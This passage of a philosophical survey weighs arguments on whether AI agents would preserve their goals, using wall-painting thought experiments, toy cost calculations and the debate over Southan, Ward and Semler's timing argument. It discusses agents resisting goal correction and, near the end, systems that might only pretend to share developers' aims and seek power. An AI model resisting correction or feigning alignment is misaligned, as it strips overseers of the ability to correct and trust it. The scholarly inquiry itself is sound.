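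*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines terms for these differences in strength. A ranking of future decision trees is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two actions is always at least as likely to take the one that leads to the higher-ranked tree. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take that action, and absolutely convergent if the agent is almost certain to take it. In a single case, a two-in-three chance of keeping one's desires would fit strict convergence but is far too low for absolute convergence.

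### What it costs to keep a goal

So far keeping the agent's desires has been free. A toy calculation, which is not Gallow's, adds a cost. Two outcomes have values x and y, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that keeps its goal gets the better outcome. If another goal replaces it, the agent is equally likely to get either. Keeping the goal costs c, so it is worthwhile when

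max(x, y) − c > (x + y)/2

which is the same as |x − y| > 2c. On a square with sides of length 1, the pairs that meet this condition form two triangles in opposite corners. Together they have an area of (1 − 2c)², which is the probability that keeping the goal is worthwhile. When keeping it is free, the probability is 1. It falls to 0.64 at a cost of 0.1 and 0.36 at a cost of 0.2, and drops below one half once the cost exceeds about 0.15.

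These sacrifices are small compared with the best possible outcome, but losing the goal does little harm either. The agent loses only 1/6 on average, because the two outcomes are often close in value and it still picks the better one half the time under its new goal. With ten outcomes instead of two, the average loss would be about 0.41, so an agent with more options later would have more reason to make a sacrifice to keep its goal.

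The similarity of the new goal to the old one matters too. If the new goal picks the outcome that the old one would have picked with probability q, losing the old goal costs (1 − q) × |x − y| on average. As long as c is less than 1 − q, keeping the goal is worthwhile with probability

(1 − c/(1 − q))²

and otherwise it is never worthwhile.

| Chance that the new goal picks the better outcome | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.2 |
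|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The wall case is unusually favourable to goal preservation. After the change, the agent would always choose the colour that its old goal ranks last. The two colours are at opposite ends of the scale, and the fee is only a tenth of the difference between them. An agent with a milder preference for blue, or one that would usually still choose blue after the change, might reasonably decline to pay the fee.

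### From a useful means to a likely action

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. The weakest is that certain things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that these agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish the strongest claim, which predictions of catastrophe depend on.

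His paper is about power, but the distinctions also apply to keeping a goal. The weakest claim is plausible for any agent that acts on whatever goal it has at the time. Gallow's result partly supports the middle claim in some decisions. Neither result shows how much an agent would sacrifice to keep its goal. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent might pay a small fee to keep wanting a blue wall but refuse to deceive its owner to preserve that goal.

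*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related point about self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. Predicting whether an agent will try to preserve itself therefore requires assumptions about what its goals are and how much each one counts.

Even the weakest claim depends on what it means for an act to promote a goal, which Sharadin examines in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024). The natural answer is that the act makes success more likely, but this requires something to compare it with. Comparing it with doing nothing fails when, for example, a job applicant will get the job only if he does nothing more. Doing nothing is then the only way to promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin concludes that anyone who explains promotion by probability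 should always compare two specific acts, so that doing one rather than the other promotes a goal if it makes success more likely.

Comparative reasons like this can sound more alarming than they are. Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants by eating people than by eating poison. He therefore has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but this should worry his neighbours only if he is likely to face that choice. Sharadin uses this point to argue against the claim that nearly any superintelligent agent would have a dangerous reason to acquire extreme resources. Extreme resources may be more useful than none, but they are no more useful than moderate ones to someone who wants a stick of gum.

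In the wall case, if the agent will act on its later goal, paying the fee raises the chance of a blue wall from 0 to 1 compared with doing nothing, but doesn't raise it compared with removing the green paint, which also guarantees a blue wall. Whether the agent has a reason to keep its goal therefore depends on which alternative paying the fee is compared with.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal by making the world match it better. He argues that owning more resources doesn't usually do this in itself. By the same reasoning, still wanting a blue wall on Tuesday doesn't in itself make the wall bluer, although the painting that follows does. The account supports goal preservation only if it counts these later effects.

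Another of his objections, that extreme resources may be useful to have even when pursuing them is too difficult or risky to be worthwhile, has less force when applied to goal preservation. An agent already has its goal and often needs to do nothing to keep it. The difficulty of keeping the goal matters only when something threatens it, as the overnight change does in the wall case.

### Goals that come from training

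Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an artificial agent's desires are random, although the people who build such agents don't choose goals at random. He acknowledges that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than any other particular thing. One reader of his draft argued that probabilities for goals are arbitrary unless they are the ones that actual training produces.

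Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which rearranges an agent's values among the states it could reach and counts how many arrangements favour keeping more options open. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers produces someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of arrangements that favour some crime from one half to three quarters without making him any more likely to commit one.

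Such counts also depend on how finely one divides the options. The theorem treats being shut down as a single state that the agent can't leave, so most arrangements favour avoiding it. Thorstad imagines replacing it with a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep, and the same method then favours going there. Dividing "change its desires" into nine options likewise reduced the chance of goal preservation from 67% to 18%.

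This objection weakens the case for expecting an agent with an unknown goal to preserve that goal, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to change it. Training could make goal preservation more likely than the random model implies. For example, an agent trained to care strongly about results and not at all about which goals it has would never prefer a change that led to worse results. Training could also make goal preservation less likely, for example by giving the agent a strong wish to accept correction.

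Designers who correct an agent will often want to adjust its goal only slightly, and in the toy calculation an agent has little reason to resist a new goal similar to its own. But goals that produce similar behavior in training may lead to very different actions elsewhere. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent that foresaw such situations could expect a correction to set back its present goal a great deal, even if the correction barely changed its behavior in training.

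## 2025 and 2026: whether giving up a goal breaks a rule linking means to ends

Gallow's calculations assume that an agent has a reason to keep its goal whenever losing it would lead to a worse outcome as judged by that goal. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that means-rationality never requires an agent to act on such a reason. In their view, an agent that gives up a goal never simultaneously has the goal and neglects something it must do to achieve it. Critics answered them in online discussions, where Southan defended the paper.

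### Ronya and Marian

Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she reconsiders this goal and gives it up. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. Nobody offered her cake while she had the goal, so she never failed to act on it. By the time she declines the cake, she no longer has the goal, so she doesn't need to accept it.

Marian wants to paint a wall blue. In one critic's simplified version of the example, the job takes two days, and on the first day she can press a button to preserve her goal. She knows that if she doesn't press it, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. If she spends the first day painting and ignores the button, she will put her brushes away on the second day, but by then she will have no goal that requires them.

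The general argument has four steps:

- Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
- Before the agent gives up a goal, it takes the means that the goal requires at that time.
- Afterwards the goal is no longer the agent's, so means-rationality doesn't require it to take any means to that goal.
- So at no time does the agent neglect a required means to a goal it has.

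By this reasoning, the agent in the wall case does nothing irrational if it declines to pay 1 on Monday and paints the wall green on Tuesday. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that an agent can rationally keep a goal because keeping it usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it, but they deny that rationality requires the agent to do so.

The critics mostly attack the second step. On Monday the agent wants a blue wall and knows it won't get one unless it pays. Paying therefore looks like a means its goal requires, yet the agent doesn't pay.

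### Reasons that don't concern means

An agent could have other reasons to keep its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Suppose someone offers a pacifist a pill that would make him want to kill. If he believes that killing is wrong, he has a reason to refuse, but this reason comes from his view of which ends are right. Bostrom and Omohundro can't rely on such a reason, because the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't assume that there are moral truths for an agent to recognise.

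Given his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom also can't expect a very intelligent agent to have good reasons for its ends. Ends-rationality wouldn't reliably protect goals anyway, because an agent that examined the reasons for its goal might find them poor and drop the goal.

Another possible reason is the agent's own good. The last person on Earth might abandon her goal of keeping her values consistent and let them conflict. If consistency was good for her, she would have made herself worse off, which is a mistake of prudence rather than a choice of bad means to an end. An artificial agent might have no well-being, so it couldn't make even that mistake. The argument assumes an agent without well-being because Bostrom's thesis is meant to cover such agents too.

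If we set aside these reasons and code that stops an agent from changing its goal, only a rule linking means to ends could require the agent to keep its goal.

### Two readings of the rule

Philosophers disagree about how to state that rule. Let E mean that an agent has a certain end, B that it believes it will achieve the end only by taking a certain means, and M that it takes the means, all at the same time. Let O stand for "rationality requires that". The two readings are:

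- wide-scope: O[¬(E ∧ B ∧ ¬M)]
- narrow-scope: (E ∧ B) → O[M]

The wide-scope rule forbids the combination of having an end, believing a means is necessary for it, and not taking that means. The narrow-scope rule requires an agent that has the end and the belief to take the means.

Suppose a woman intends to catch a 6 a.m. train and believes she will catch it only if she sets an alarm, but she doesn't set one. She breaks both rules. Under the wide-scope rule, she can fix this by setting the alarm, giving up the train, or ceasing to believe she needs an alarm. Under the narrow-scope rule, as long as she intends to catch the train and believes she needs an alarm, she has to set one.

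The symmetry objection is that the wide-scope rule treats these three remedies as equally good. If the woman talks herself into believing that she will wake up unaided, merely because she hates alarms, she satisfies the rule by wishful thinking. Giving up the train is harder to judge. It makes sense if she decides she would rather sleep, but seems strange if she still thinks the trip is worth an early start.

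The narrow-scope rule has a different problem. If someone believes she can achieve one of her ends only by killing her rival, the rule requires her to intend to kill him. The wide-scope rule lets her give up the end instead. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains, if she can change neither her end nor her belief, she can comply only by intending the murder. If she ought to comply, and ought to take the necessary means to whatever she ought to do, then she ought to intend the murder. The entry adds that a similar problem arises if she merely has a reason to comply.

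The wall agent is in a similar position on Monday, with less at stake. Its goal won't change until that night, and it has no reason to doubt that it needs to pay. If paying to keep the goal counts as a means to a blue wall, the agent can follow the wide-scope rule on Monday only by paying, which the narrow-scope rule also requires.

| Time | Wide-scope rule | Narrow-scope rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the decision about the fee | The agent complies, since it is neglecting nothing | The agent complies, for the same reason |
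| Monday, when it declines to pay | It breaks the rule if keeping the goal is a necessary means, and otherwise complies | The same |
| Overnight, when the goal changes | It complies, because it no longer has the end | The rule no longer applies |
| Tuesday, when it paints the wall green | It complies, because it doesn't have the end | The rule doesn't apply |

An agent that declines to pay breaks either both rules or neither, so choosing between the rules doesn't settle the dispute. The answer depends on whether keeping a goal can itself be a means that the goal requires.

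Ronya's case is less clear, because she gives up her goal simply by deciding to. As soon as she has decided, she no longer has the goal, so neither rule requires her to do anything for it. Someone persuaded by the symmetry objection might say that she has complied in an inferior way, like the woman who talks herself out of needing an alarm. A critic can also point out that people begin an action before they complete it, so if Ronya began dropping her goal while she still had it, she was briefly working against it.

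### The delay objection

Marian and the wall agent each knowingly pass up a chance to preserve the goal, hours before losing it. Southan, Ward and Semler call the resulting criticism the delay objection. According to this objection, Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be unless she presses it.

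The stricter formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy appears to support the critics, since Marian intends the end but not the means that she believes she must intend now. Unlike the doctoral student with her final paperwork, she can't trust herself to take the means later, because she knows she will have lost interest in the wall by the second day.

One could try to excuse the wall agent by pointing out that it hasn't started to paint. In Sergio Tenenbaum's theory, developed in *Rational Powers in Action*, instrumental requirements apply to an agent because of what it is intentionally doing, not what it merely intends to do. The requirements would therefore apply to Marian, who is already painting, but might not yet apply to the wall agent. Brunero, in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, argues that this theory is too narrow, because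 people can be instrumentally irrational about things they intend but haven't begun. Someone who intends to fly abroad on Friday and knowingly lets her passport expire on Wednesday has already made a mistake, even if she hasn't packed.

The timing argument relies on a different defence. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that an agent normally breaks the rule if it ensures now that it will later lack the means to its goal. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian loses her goal, the wall will stay unfinished, but by then she will no longer want to finish it. She never fails to achieve a goal she still has, so they conclude that means-rationality doesn't forbid her from causing the later failure.

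The critics reply that someone is means-irrational when they neglect a means they believe necessary to their goal, whether or not they achieve it. Suppose a man wants to cross to an island and believes that he must book a place on the ferry, but he doesn't bother. He gets across because someone else cancels, but he was still irrational not to book. Another man books and arrives early, but a storm prevents him from crossing. He did nothing irrational, even though he failed to reach the island. Whether Marian is irrational on the first day therefore doesn't depend on whether she still has the goal when the wall goes unfinished.

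This is a strong reply, because in the original argument, too, an agent is irrational only if it neglects a required means to a goal it has. The answer to the delay objection replaces that test with whether the agent ever fails at a goal while it has that goal.

### Throwing away the paint

We can compare the two tests by varying what the agent gives up. In each case, the agent wants a blue wall on Monday and there is one tin of blue paint.

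- Wasted paint: the agent pours the paint away and still wants a blue wall on Tuesday.
- Wasted paint with a friend: a friend has promised to paint the wall blue on Tuesday with the agent's paint, whatever the agent wants by then. The agent's goal will change overnight and nothing can prevent it. The agent pours the paint away.
- Lost goal with a friend: the same friend will paint the wall blue, and the agent leaves the paint for him. It could pay to keep its goal but doesn't.
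- Lost goal: there is no friend. The agent doesn't pay, its goal changes, and it paints the wall green.

| Case | Is the wall blue? | Does the agent fail at a goal it still has? | Does it neglect a necessary means on Monday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted paint | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wasted paint with a friend | No | No | Yes |
| Lost goal with a friend | Yes | No | No |
| Lost goal | No | No | Disputed |

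Pouring the paint away is clearly irrational in the case without a friend, and it seems just as irrational when a friend is coming to use it. The agent wants a blue wall and throws away the only means of getting one. The coming change of goal doesn't excuse this, since the friend would have painted the wall blue regardless. Yet by Tuesday the agent no longer wants a blue wall, so it never fails at a goal it still has. If that were enough to excuse an agent that loses its goal, it would also excuse this agent for pouring the paint away.

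Southan, Ward and Semler limit their exception to the goal itself, so they needn't approve of wasting the paint. But they then need another explanation of why a goal differs from a tin of paint. One possibility is that the paint counts as a means only because the agent has the goal. An agent wants paint in order to get a blue wall, but it doesn't usually have the goal of a blue wall as a way of getting one. Perhaps a goal can't be a means to its own fulfilment, because it is what makes other things means.

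This is hard to accept given the case in which the agent loses its goal but a friend finishes the wall. On Monday, the agent can give up its goal without any loss because the friend will do the painting. Without the friend, the wall will be blue only if the agent still wants to paint it. The goal then serves the same purpose as the friend's promise, which is to get someone to paint on Tuesday.

Suppose the agent could pay 1 on Monday either to hire the friend or to keep its goal. By the blue function, each option is worth 9 and doing neither is worth 0. Since either would be enough, neither is necessary, and a rule about necessary means requires only that the agent do one or the other. Tenenbaum's theory, as Brunero describes it, also covers means that aren't necessary. On either approach, it would be odd to require an agent that could only hire the friend to do so, but allow an agent that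 could only keep its goal to refuse.

Wishes about what happens after one's death raise the same difficulty. A woman may want Venice to survive her and believe that it will only if she signs a will leaving money for its sea defences. If she doesn't sign, any failure will come when she no longer has goals. Few people would say that means-rationality therefore permits her to leave the will unsigned. A defender of the exception can answer that she never gave up her wish, and that people often regard the wishes of the dead as still theirs. But this answer doesn't cover the agent that pours away the paint its friend needs, because that agent's wish does change.

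### The goal and the agent's having it

Southan, Ward and Semler also consider the goal-first objection, which holds that means-rationality serves the goal itself, so achieving the goal matters even if the agent no longer has it. To apply this to Ronya, one critic supposed that she wants to minimise the number of times someone offers her cake and she doesn't eat it. She expects one such failure if she gives up her goal and none if she keeps it, so on this view she should keep it on Monday night.

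The answer to this criticism is that Ronya expects no failures either way. When she declines the cake on Tuesday, the only goal she fails to meet is one she no longer has.

Whether this answer works depends on what Ronya wanted on Monday. Some goals are conditional on what the agent wants later. A woman who plans to have dessert tomorrow if she feels like it hasn't failed if she skips it because she doesn't want any. Many people want cake in this way, which makes Ronya's choice look harmless. But someone who wants a forest to survive usually wants it to survive even if she stops caring about it.

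The agent in the wall case could have either kind of goal:

- unconditional: the wall is blue on Tuesday
- conditional: if the agent wants a blue wall on Tuesday, the wall is blue

Suppose achieving the goal is worth 10. An agent with the conditional goal gets 10 if it lets its wish for blue lapse, because the condition is then false and nothing remains to be done. It would get only 9 by paying, so it doesn't pay. An agent with the unconditional goal gets 0 if it lets the wish lapse and 9 if it pays. The agent in the wall case has the unconditional goal by stipulation, because the blue function depends only on colours and money.

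Means-rationality would not turn an unconditional goal into a conditional one, just as it would not turn a wish for a blue wall into a wish for a blue or green one. The answer to the goal-first objection therefore works for agents that care about a goal only while they have it, but Bostrom's claim also covers agents whose goals don't have this condition.

### Whether a goal needs a desire

One critic argued that the timing argument seems plausible only because it separates goals from desires. On this view, an employee who tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to finish it, is more or less lying. Having a goal means being disposed to choose whatever seems likely to achieve it, so an agent with the goal of a blue wall would also reject a decision to stop wanting blue.

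Southan prefers a broad definition, which covers any end an agent pursues for its own sake, however little it resembles a human desire. Since nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like, he doesn't want to assume that it would care about things as people do, especially if it felt no pleasure.

Southan also doubts that a deeper attachment to a goal would mean that an agent should protect it. He imagines Ally, an altruist who treats everyone's interests as her own, and Egon, an egoist who wants to satisfy only his own interests. Their relationship to their goals may differ from that of an artificial agent whose goal is to destroy buildings. But Southan would want to know why this difference means that they should protect their goals, and he doubts that he would accept the explanation.

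The critic has a point about agents that do nothing for their supposed goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think a tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of having an intention or a desire. On that view, an agent with no such tendency would have no goal to give up. But an agent can have a tendency without always acting on it. Marian spends a whole day painting, so it would be strange to say that she never wanted a blue wall just because she ignored one button. If having a goal included protecting it by definition, the claim that agents protect their goals would be true but useless for predicting what Marian will do.

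It matters whether a goal is an intention or a preference. In the online discussion, Southan defined a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. People can drop an intention by making a decision. A man who intends to visit Rome, learns that he must book today, and decides not to book has normally stopped intending to go. Similarly, the wall agent arguably stops intending to have a blue wall when it knowingly declines the only means to one. It would then break neither rule, even on Monday, because it would drop the end as it turned down the means.

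This is probably the best defence of the timing argument, but it works less well for preferences. The man who decides against Rome may still rank a visit above everything else he could do that week. If so, dropping the intention makes his attitudes consistent but leaves him with a choice he ranks lower. In the wall case, the goal is what the agent's utility function ranks highly, and on Monday that function still assigns 9 to paying and 0 to not paying. Before bedtime, the agent can stop intending to have a blue wall, but its ranking won't change until that night.

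### How an agent values a future without its goal

Several critics concluded that the argument applies only to agents that don't judge the future by their current goal. One described a paperclip maker choosing between two actions that each produce ten paperclips, one of which also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. If the agent counts only the paperclips it makes in the next step, the actions are equally good and it may take either. If it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, it will keep its goal, because an agent that wants cakes won't make any more paperclips. Another critic pointed out that looking just two steps ahead can be enough to make an agent prefer keeping its goal.

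An agent might instead look far ahead but judge each future outcome by the goals it would have at that time. Critics noted that such an agent would have a reason to adopt goals that are very easy to achieve, like the hedonistic agents of Everitt and colleagues.

Southan answered that the paper assumes neither kind of agent. It doesn't rely on any specific utility function, and it claims only that giving up a goal wouldn't dissatisfy an agent, not that doing so would satisfy one. He suggested that an agent could judge the future by its current goal and still regard a failure as irrelevant if the agent would no longer have that goal by then.

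To test this suggestion in the wall case, suppose the agent ignores the wall's colour in any future where it no longer wants blue. If a blue wall is worth 10 and a green wall 0, paying gives it 9 and not paying gives it 0, so it pays. But the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can equally well assign 0 to a blue wall and −10 to a green one. Paying is then worth −1, while not paying is still worth 0 because the agent ignores the green wall, so it lets its goal change.

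More generally, let a green wall be worth a and a blue wall a + 10. The agent compares a + 9 with 0, and it pays only if a is greater than −9. The value of a, which normally makes no difference to what an agent prefers, decides the outcome here because the agent counts the wall in one branch and not in the other. An agent that values the future in this way must therefore also regard a wall of the wrong colour as a loss and one of the right colour as no great gain, which doesn't follow from its ranking of walls.

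Counting Ronya's failures has the same effect. She expects none whether she keeps her goal or gives it up, so the two options seem equally good. If she counted successes instead, she would expect to eat one cake by keeping the goal and none by giving it up. An agent may care only about avoiding failure, but means-rationality doesn't require it to.

Critics can rely on Omohundro's reasoning when an agent applies its current utility function to every branch. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a response to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig that predates the timing argument, draws a stronger conclusion. It says that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function, and foresees which actions would alter that function, will never choose such an action. Häggström's captured paperclip machine shows that "never" is too strong, but the reasoning does apply to the wall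 agent, which would have to choose 0 over 9 to change its goal.

Southan, Ward and Semler could reply that their claim concerns only the requirement to take necessary means to one's ends, which is weaker than the requirement to maximise utility. That reply would defend the claim but make it less relevant to Omohundro's argument, because Omohundro assumes that the agent chooses whatever it expects to be best by its present utility function.

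### What the argument leaves open about behaviour

Even if the timing argument succeeds, it doesn't show that agents will give up their goals. An agent may be very unlikely to do something even when doing it wouldn't be irrational. Ronya may rationally keep her goal or drop it, and the argument gives no reason to expect one choice more than the other.

For the same reason, refuting a requirement to keep goals doesn't by itself refute the claim that agents tend to keep them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* describes the claim it rejects as being about what a rational agent will tend to do, whereas Bostrom's version is mainly a prediction about agents that are good at getting what they want. Even if means-rationality leaves the wall agent free to pay or not, the agent will still pay if it generally chooses whatever its current utility function ranks highest, and an observer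 who knows this can predict it. The timing argument affects such predictions only if they depend on the premise that an agent would be irrational to do otherwise.

Southan describes the paper as having a "narrow target". It shows at most that instrumental rationality alone is no reason to expect an artificial agent to preserve its goal, and he accepts that there could be other reasons. A critic offered some, arguing that people mostly judge the future by what they care about now, that present AI systems seem to do so to some extent, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. On this view, developers are likely to build systems that protect their own goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, a powerful system might seek more power to pursue them.

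The critic added that training might favour systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Such a system may have less to learn than one that adopts everything people want, so training might produce it first. Whether this happens depends on how training works, so it can't be settled by a rule about means and ends.

Southan called the argument from how people build AI systems plausible, but said it needs more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom might like. They wanted a claim that would hold for any likely superintelligence, even one radically different from today's systems, whereas this argument is strong only if a superintelligence turns out not to be totally alien.
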